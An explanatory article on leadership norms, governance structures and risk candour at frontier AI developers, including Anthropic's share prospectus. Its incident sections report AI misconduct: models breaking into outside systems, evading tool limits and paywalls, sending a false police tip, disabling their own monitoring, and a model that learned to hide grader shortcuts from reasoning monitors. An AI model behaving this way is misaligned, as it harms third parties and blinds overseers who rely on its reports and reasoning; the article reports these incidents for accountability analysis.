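# Leadership norms and organisational design for developers of transformative AI

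## Who builds transformative AI and what is asked of its leaders

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify how such a system would work. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by what a system can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would probably be transformative too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that what people can do with AI "will dwarf what people could do with steam engines or electricity".

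Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are few of them, and their leaders make decisions whose risks fall largely on people outside the company. Over the past decade, these leaders, their critics and outside researchers have developed expectations for how the leaders should behave, along with corporate arrangements meant to hold them to those expectations.

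### The developers and their legal form

Seven outside experts grade nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Developer | Legal form in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, with shares on the stock market; a separate trust may elect most of its directors |
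| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company |
| xAI | Part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (China) | Ordinary for-profit companies |
| Mistral (Europe) | Ordinary for-profit company |

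In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its owners. Holden Karnofsky's essay *What AI companies can do today to help* (Cold Takes, 2023) explains that this duty worries people who fear an AI catastrophe because shareholders might sue a standard corporation for holding back a profitable model that its leaders thought too dangerous to release.

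A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. As Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), its directors must balance the shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. This requirement does not specify how much weight each should get. A company can also give up PBC status. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation in 2023, dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it, and was still claiming it in court a year later.

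Five of the nine developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have also published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it.

### Norm, structure and law

Debate about these companies often conflates leadership norms, organisational structures and laws. A leadership norm is a standard of conduct that people expect of an organisation's leaders, whether or not the law requires it. A structure determines who can make leaders comply, including who appoints them, who can veto a release and whom an auditor reports to. A law is a rule that the state enforces, even on those unwilling to follow it.

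Suppose an engineer believes that a model is dangerous and that managers are ignoring the problem. The norm is that leaders should want to hear about it. The structure might be an anonymous reporting line that bypasses those managers and goes to the board. The law in California and Illinois bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires developers to keep an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

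Any of the three can exist without the others. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In that case, the structure was stronger than the norm. The norm was stronger than the structure on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary. The headline of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reflects their status, since the companies have given their word but no statute backs it.

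Norms can also become legal duties. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026), these agreements require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security.

### Where the norms came from

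The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is the best-known early statement. Its most quoted sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is ordinarily owed to a party who can sue over a breach, and humanity cannot sue, so the sentence expresses a moral duty rather than a legally enforceable one. OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised, in some circumstances, to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. The Charter also holds that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough, so the tension between leading the race and slowing it was already present in 2018.

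In his February 2023 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that an AI company may one day have to do something good for the world but bad for its profits, such as declining to deploy a very lucrative model, and that it should prepare while the stakes are still low. It could choose a legal form that permits such a decision, work out in advance when it would stop training, and take on only staff and investors who had been told that it might act against its financial interests. He also wanted companies to make public commitments, though generally non-binding ones, since he thought nobody could foresee the circumstances well enough to bind themselves sensibly. He urged companies to avoid hype as well, arguing that flashy demonstrations attract money and careless competitors.

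Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He now works at Anthropic himself, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His essay still offers a useful test for readers who doubt a company's good intentions, which is to ask whether the wish to sell more would have justified the same decision.

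Five norms recur in this literature, and each can require a sacrifice, which is the right way to fail Karnofsky's test. Candour means telling boards, staff, investors, governments and the public what one believes about risk, even when this will frighten customers or invite regulation. A long time horizon means giving weight to consequences well past the next product or funding round. Leaders should also accept being overruled, which means leaving real power with others and respecting their use of it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back four days later. Similarly, leaders should be open to dissent from employees and checks by independent evaluators. The fifth norm, restraint towards rivals, means that a company does not answer every competitor's release with a faster one.

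### Why these leaders in particular

The argument for holding leaders to a special standard begins with who would be harmed. If a model helps someone build a weapon, or escapes its operators' control, most of the victims will be people who never bought the product and have no vote on the board. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so even directors who serve them faithfully may take risks that the public would refuse.

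To object, the public would need to know what the leaders know. Developers see and use a model before anyone outside the company does. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the Future of Life Institute found no other company that disclosed even that much. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well an AI company is governed, because the company has to publish so little.

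Competition also discourages companies from delaying a release. The company that delays is the only one to lose customers and try its investors' patience, while everyone shares any gain in safety, which may vanish when a rival releases the same capability a month later. By July 2026, according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when danger approached, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

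Finally, some errors are permanent. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer cannot recall them as a carmaker would recall a faulty car. A society can let companies make reversible mistakes, then compensate the victims and tighten the rules, but somebody has to prevent the permanent ones, and the people best placed to do so work inside the company.

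Chemical plants also endanger their neighbours, banks also know more than their supervisors, and drug companies also race each other, so the case for special norms depends mostly on the fourth step, which is open to dispute. Altman now calls OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models and learning from each. If dangers keep arriving gradually enough for developers to learn from them, special norms matter much less. But one false alarm over a weak model is little evidence that they will, and Altman himself expects periods when developers must solve serious safety problems before they go further.

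### The case against special norms

Some critics think the existing legal system is adequate. Courts can hold companies liable for the harm they cause. Meta has faced a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and families have brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google. Legislatures can add duties where the courts fall short. Company law may also be less of an obstacle than Karnofsky feared, since American courts give directors wide latitude in business decisions, and a board could defend holding back a dangerous model as prudent.

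On this view, special structures may do harm. Governance Intelligence, reporting on a 2026 paper about AI companies' self-appointed "mission guardians", says that directors insulated from investors may protect the mission but may also answer to nobody. In the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that the companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, when other groups in the technology world may pose a greater threat to their missions.

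Liability, however, fails in the case that matters most to the four-step argument. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and damages are paid only after the harm is done. Regulation could act sooner, but Duball reported in September 2026 that the US government had chosen to stay with self-regulation for the major developers.

Other critics want more constraint and suspect that talk of responsible leadership helps companies delay it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal structures differ widely, and concluded that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when money and mission conflict. Basis Point Insight's commentary *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of PBC status "ethics-washing". Companies can also rewrite their principles. The five that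 Altman set out in April 2026 omit both the Charter's duty to humanity and its promise to assist a rival. Fortune (2026) traced the changes in OpenAI's mission statement through its filings and quoted a critic who fears that nobody will be able to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission does not explicitly mention it.

This is a strong objection to norms as a substitute for law, but it is weaker when the law does not yet exist, as is the case for the industry now. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

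### The 2023 survey of experts

Three months after Karnofsky's essay, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, tried to find out which practices experts already agreed on. They hoped to contribute to a process in which companies experiment, voluntary best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down and legislators turn them into law.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to take the survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Between 26 April and 8 May, 51 of them replied, about half from the companies. Karnofsky was one of the 33 who agreed to be named. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

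Respondents strongly supported a company's checks on its own models, but gave much weaker support to steps that involve competitors or give up a lead. The average score was 1.39. Risk assessment before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9, followed at 1.8 by third-party model audits, restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws. About 98% of respondents agreed with each of these. The only statement without majority support was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models (0.4). Not deploying models far more capable than any existing ones (0.6) and letting rivals' researchers scrutinise a model before release (0.7) also scored near the bottom.

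Company staff were the most enthusiastic group overall, at 1.54 compared with 1.16 for academics. They were less enthusiastic than everyone else about pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.4 compared with 1.9), but the sample was small and this difference was not statistically significant.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked the experts themselves, probably favouring people they knew, and had not asked them for their reasons. They also suspected that abstract wording had increased agreement, since nobody had to say what an adequate audit involves or whether it should start now or in five years. The survey shows only that a few dozen insiders endorsed a list in principle, without having to give anything up.

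At a workshop held alongside it, 21 participants discussed the obstacles, including the incentive to race and the fear that cooperation between companies would breach antitrust law. Another was liability, because a risk that a company identifies and discloses may become evidence against it in court. This complicates the case for relying on lawsuits, since they can penalise companies for disclosures that overseers need.

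### What developers have adopted since

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Progress since then has been uneven. The table compares the survey's scores with the Future of Life Institute's findings from July 2026.

| Practice | Mean agreement, 2023 | Position in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Established at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; growing at Meta; patchy or absent elsewhere |
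| Third-party model audits | 1.8 | Some outside testing at the leading companies, but almost no independent review of their own evaluations |
| Pausing when dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 | Four companies have weakened or voided earlier pledges |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 1.5 | In place at the three leaders and Meta |
| Board risk committee | 1.4 | The OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee; reviewers found no board power over deployment in Meta's framework |
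| Treating internal use like public release | 1.0 | Risks from internal use remain under-examined |

Audits and board oversight may soon change. The companies behind the September accord, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, have agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

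## Candour about risk

The auditors that developers have agreed to hire will rely largely on what the companies show them, as boards, investors and governments do. If leaders hide or distort the risks, all these checks on them will work badly.

A candid leader discloses incidents, failed safeguards, broken or changed commitments, and their own beliefs about catastrophe. Beliefs are the hardest for outsiders to check, because they can do little more than compare what the leader tells different audiences. Incidents leave logs and sometimes victims who can speak up. Outside testers can find some failed safeguards by attacking a model. Changed commitments should be the easiest to spot, because anyone who kept the old document can compare it with the new one.

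People also argue about changed commitments, and the standard example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees told a longtime critic of the company on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast". Yet the original text only implied that Anthropic would pause, and it let the company revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and within a week SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, also accuses Anthropic of dropping a commitment to plan for pauses and not being forthright about it in public.

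Anthropic published the escape clause from the start. But if the employees' account is right, leaders let staff keep believing the company had made a firmer promise than it had, and that belief made Anthropic a more attractive place to work.

### What pulls leaders towards silence or exaggeration

A board learns most of what it knows about a model from the executives it supervises. An executive who expects the directors to delay a launch has a reason to describe the test results too favourably, and one who wants money for a large training run has a reason to overstate how close a rival is. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

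Leaders are trying to recruit and keep staff who could work almost anywhere. Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted a researcher named Coxon, who joined in 2026. According to the website The State of AI, he later told a newspaper that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing. A leader who told every applicant this would hire fewer of them. Bad news also leaks, which tempts executives to share it with only a few people. Employees who feel misled sometimes resign publicly.

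Leaders have a reason to keep quiet about bad news because investors can respond by driving down the share price. But investors also reward technology that sounds irresistible, so a warning about how powerful AI will become can also help to sell it.

Governments can regulate a company, buy from it or punish it, and Anthropic has experienced punishment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts that President Trump said in February he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic still briefed the White House in October about its models' misbehaviour on government websites. Giving such material to an opponent in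 court is risky, so it is better evidence of candour than a warning that makes the product look impressive, although the agencies might have found out anyway. Leaders can also exaggerate to governments, for instance by overstating a foreign rival's progress to win contracts or lighter rules.

A leader who talks to the public about AI risk may cause panic and may be ridiculed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), complains that sensational voices once dominated the debate with language that reminded people of religion or science fiction, and that this provoked a backlash. He thinks the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" and asks for a sober, factual discussion of that danger. He therefore has a reason to use moderate language that is unrelated to share prices, and a mild tone alone doesn't show that a leader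 is hiding a belief.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a company must submit before it first sells shares to the American public. The filing contains the prospectus, which describes the company's finances, its governance and the ways investors could lose money. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Meta first sold shares in 2012, as a social network, so its word count is little evidence of how it would describe AI today.

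The passage that made headlines is cautious when read in full. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In this sentence, Anthropic reports the concerns without saying whether its management shares them, how likely the outcome is, or whether today's safeguards are appropriate. Elsewhere it concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete", and a reader who combines the two passages reaches a more alarming conclusion than the company draws.

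People at Anthropic are more direct when they speak for themselves. Nolan reports Amodei's own estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity alongside the filing, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) gives the estimate of Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety researchers.

| Subject | Statements outside the prospectus | Wording in the prospectus |
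| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of catastrophe | Amodei: 10–25%. Hubinger: above 10% within the next decade | "Concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company |
| Speed | Amodei, September 2026: in six months to a year, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the internet | Models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place |
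| Difficulty of control | Amodei: the world is closer to "real danger" than in 2023 | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so the ability to measure their alignment "may decline" |

The prospectus is much vaguer than Amodei's essay about likelihood and speed, but it is more specific about control and contains other blunt admissions. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests, and that models including its own had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

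In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely, accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger. He objects that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that the company treats alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend, as a mostly prosaic matter. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also believes it understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which investors would surely want to know about.

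Mills disagreed and called the document "an unusually candid warning", but the two are largely judging different things. Mills is right about incidents and failed safeguards, which Anthropic describes as facts. Mowshowitz's charge holds for Anthropic's beliefs, because the sentence on existential risk attributes the fear to unnamed people and hedges it with conditions. His charge is weaker on loss of control, since Anthropic also writes plainly that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

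Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", which means using AI models to build better AI models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. Anthropic also warns that this research could take AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Investors can therefore learn from a single document that the company's route to profit is also one of its main sources of danger. They learn less about what Anthropic would do if it had to choose between profit and safety. According to The Straits Times, the company described the returns on its safety spending as unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models.

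### How securities law shapes the wording

American law makes companies that sell shares to the public describe what could go wrong. Item 105 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires them to disclose the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in a registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

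The State of AI argues that this liability sets the prospectus apart from Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk. It says that such talk had done Anthropic little harm for five years and had helped the company stand out as the safety-conscious developer. In a prospectus, management makes a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy the stock.

The same liability produces boilerplate. Leaving out a risk may expose the company to a lawsuit, while adding an unnecessary one only makes the section more tedious to read. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied it, under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. So lawyers list nearly every risk, write about what "could" or "may" happen, and avoid committing the company to an estimate. To limit this, the Commission has since 2020 required a summary of no more than two pages when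 the risk section exceeds 15 pages. It also discourages generic risks that would apply to any company. Anthropic's risk section is about six times the 15-page threshold.

In a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. This probably helps explain why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

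Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a company has to describe a catastrophe only to the extent that it would hurt investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that a flaw in one model could spread to its successors in ways that are hard to detect, but describes the consequence as damage to its ability to deploy "useful AI models". Carpenter, a political blogger, mocks this as euphemism in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026), but any company's lawyers would have written something similar, because the law is concerned with investors' losses. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) makes the more serious complaint that the law requires a warning to buyers while "nobody asked the rest of us".

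Buyers were not deterred. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the stock closed 17% above that price on 19 November, its first day of trading.

### The other developers

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Since then, their companies have diverged in how and where they discuss the danger.

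Google discusses risk mainly in technical documents. In 2025 it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome". In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI went further and accused Google of breaking promises it had made to governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. By October 2026 Google was publishing far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It has a section on whether the model can tell when it is being tested and underperform on purpose. Google also reports the reassuring finding that AI has not yet significantly accelerated AI research from end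 to end. A specialist can check much of this, but an ordinary reader would struggle to tell from it how worried Google's leaders are.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, devoted two sentences to risk in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Musk, xAI's owner, said at the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. By contrast, SpaceX's share filing, which covers xAI's chatbot Grok, warns that Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode could bring reputational harm, misinformation and regulatory scrutiny. Mills judged Anthropic the first company in modern history to include existential warnings in a prospectus. If Mills is right, the gap between the leader's stated belief and the prospectus is wider at SpaceX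 than at Anthropic.

OpenAI has become more open about incidents, while its chief executive, Altman, has become calmer in how he writes about risk. In July 2026, at about the same time as Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached real-world systems during safety testing (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In October, ABC News reported OpenAI's admission that its AI agents had disabled their own monitoring. Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His tone in *Our principles*, from April 2026, was much calmer, although he still expected serious safety problems.

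The documents describe risk more mildly than the executives do. There is weaker evidence that chief executives soften their tone before their companies sell shares. The dates don't support this for Amodei, who made his starkest short-term forecast in September 2026, weeks before the public filing. The theory fits Altman better, since OpenAI has been preparing an offering and, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), had lawyers working on it by September. But 11 years separate his two statements, and he may have changed his mind. Section 5 of the Securities Act also restricts how companies may promote their shares outside the prospectus, so lawyers commonly advise executives to say less in public around an offering. An executive who goes quiet may be following that advice.

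### Anthropic's account of unintended actions

On 9 October 2026, less than three weeks before the filing, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its model Claude had taken on real websites. The company had already disclosed worse incidents in July, when it announced that Claude models had broken into three outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

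Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, corrected that announcement. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that automated filters flagged, and the company found nothing else of similar or greater severity.

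Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, judged the real-world impact "minimal", and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

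On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a site that collects information on unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so detectives lost little or no time. But Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and Fortune's report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other coverage focused on it.

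That delay could reflect weak monitoring, if Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of the two months, or a lack of candour, if it knew and waited. The September correction suggests that monitoring was at least part of the problem, because the company had also taken months to find a break-in recorded in its own transcripts. The distinction hardly mattered to the police, who for two months had a false lead in a murder inquiry and no warning that it was false.

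Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. These are good reasons, but withholding the information left the company as the main judge of what counted as minimal. The public could judge the Philadelphia case for itself because the police spoke about it.

### Google's account of a training error

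Four days later, Google disclosed a mistake that had harmed nobody outside the company. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that went wrong.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating, such as finding a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts during training, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too, so the model was also penalised for discussing a shortcut openly.

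Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that training was working. The penalty had taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, and had damaged one of the few ways developers have to notice misbehaviour.

Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The disclosure therefore supported an existing policy, and it harmed Google much less than the police tip harmed Anthropic. It was probably more useful to other developers, though, since any of them could make the same mistake and be pleased with the result. Airlines share reports of near misses for the same reason. Google also gave before-and-after figures, so outsiders can judge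 the size of the effect for themselves.

### Are the warnings hype?

Some people see developers' warnings about AI risk as advertising. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) responded to news of Anthropic's prospectus with "Yawn", put the risk to humanity at 0%, and said he was "so burned out on the extreme rhetoric". He still wanted developers to be careful, and welcomed OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 over safety.

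Reece's estimate is a factual claim, so a leader who disagrees with it may be wrong without being insincere. The charge of hype, that leaders voice fears because fear sells, has some merit. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing its focus on safety. Leaders who forecast that AI could soon take over the internet are also telling customers that their product is powerful.

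The charge doesn't fit the incident reports nearly as well. No sales department would choose to announce that a model had sent a false murder tip to the police, or that the company had missed a break-in for months. Karnofsky's test is whether the wish to sell more would have justified the same decision, and it separates these reports from profitable warnings fairly well. It can't settle whether a profitable warning is sincere, because people who founded a company out of fear of AI would give the same warnings, and attract the same customers, as people who only wanted to sell more. Disclosures that embarrass the company are a better place to look for evidence of sincerity.

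Another objection is that warnings invite regulation that favours incumbents. Large companies can afford compliance teams and small ones can't, so a leader who frightens legislators may be keeping competitors out of the market. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by writing laws that put fewer duties on small companies. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The companies' lobbying doesn't entirely fit the objection either. Critics in the Effective Altruism Forum thread accuse Anthropic of presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight while opposing independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs. If they are right, the company wanted weaker rules than its warnings implied, which is a different failure of candour. Observers can check for this by comparing what leaders say about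 danger with the bills they support.

Openness can also spread dangerous information. A full account of how a model broke into a server would help other intruders, and publishing the results of biological weapons tests could do more harm. Developers can usually disclose an incident without revealing the method, as Anthropic did in October. But a company that decides what to redact can hide embarrassing material along with the dangerous, so someone independent has to read the full version. When METR did this for Anthropic's risk report, the withheld examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

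The hardest objection to answer is that candour may encourage racing. If Amodei announces that a decisive capability is six to 12 months away, a rival company or a foreign government may decide to speed up. Karnofsky gave a similar reason in 2023 for avoiding flashy demonstrations. But silence would hide little from competitors, who already watch one another's releases closely, and would leave only legislators and the public uninformed. Proposals for an industry-wide slowdown also depend on leaders describing the danger publicly. Still, warnings that dwell on what AI will soon be able to do carry a real risk of encouraging racing. Reports of failed safeguards carry less risk, since they give rivals a reason to be careful and no new target to chase.

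### Signs of candour

Outsiders can't see what a leader believes, but they can look for conduct that would be hard to fake, such as making a dated forecast. Anyone can check Amodei's September warning between March and September 2027 by seeing whether AI can then direct such a swarm of agents. A statement like "Advanced AI could pose risks" gives no date by which to check it.

The useful measure of candour about an incident is the time between the event, its discovery, the notice to those affected and the notice to the public. Publishing all four dates would show whether a delay came from poor monitoring or from reluctance to disclose. The false tip took two months to reach the police, and the January break-in took about eight months to reach the public. Corrections count in a company's favour. Anthropic could have left its July total at three, but it published the fourth case and explained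 why it had missed it.

To be candid about changing a commitment, a company should announce what it is removing and why before the new policy takes effect. The same announcement should state any escape clause in words a new employee would understand. xAI made no announcement when it dropped its benefit-corporation status.

The last sign of candour is that a company tells every audience the same thing about risk. The wording can differ, since a prospectus and an essay serve different purposes, but an investor who has read the prospectus should not be surprised by what the chief executive says elsewhere. Investors would learn about the break-ins and the failing safeguards from Anthropic's filing but, if Mowshowitz has read it correctly, not that the company's chief executive puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% or more.

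## Long time horizons under commercial pressure

Telling investors about a danger costs a company less than giving up revenue to reduce it. A leader with a long time horizon accepts lower revenue now, or lets a rival take the lead, to avoid harm that may come years later. The company may soon lose customers or struggle to raise its next funding round, but nobody can point to a disaster that was prevented. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test for a company like Anthropic will come when public benefit "becomes costly", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

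### What a delay is worth: an invented example

Suppose a developer could hold back a model for further testing. The delay would cut the chance of a disaster five years away by one percentage point. The disaster would cost society $5 trillion, including $1 trillion for the firm. All these figures are invented.

Value of delay = reduction in probability × loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^5

The discount rate measures how much less someone values a dollar for each year they have to wait for it. A venture investor might demand 20% a year, while governments have often used rates near 3% to appraise public projects.

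Avoiding an expected loss of $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion) in five years is worth about $4.0 billion today to a firm that discounts at 20% ($10 billion ÷ 1.2^5). It is worth about $8.6 billion at a discount rate of 3%. Society's expected saving is $50 billion, worth about $43 billion today at 3%.

| Whose losses count, and the discount rate | Value of delay | Choice if delay costs $6 billion | Choice if delay costs $15 billion |
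| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's, at 20% | $4.0 billion | Release | Release |
| The firm's, at 3% | $8.6 billion | Wait | Release |
| Society's, at 3% | $43 billion | Wait | Wait |

If delay costs $6 billion, a firm waits only if it is patient enough to discount the future at less than about 10.8%. If delay costs $15 billion, even a firm that didn't discount the future at all would release the model, because waiting would gain it only $10 billion, although society would gain nearly three times what the delay costs. Other people would bear the remaining $4 trillion of damage, and lowering the firm's discount rate doesn't make it bear their losses.

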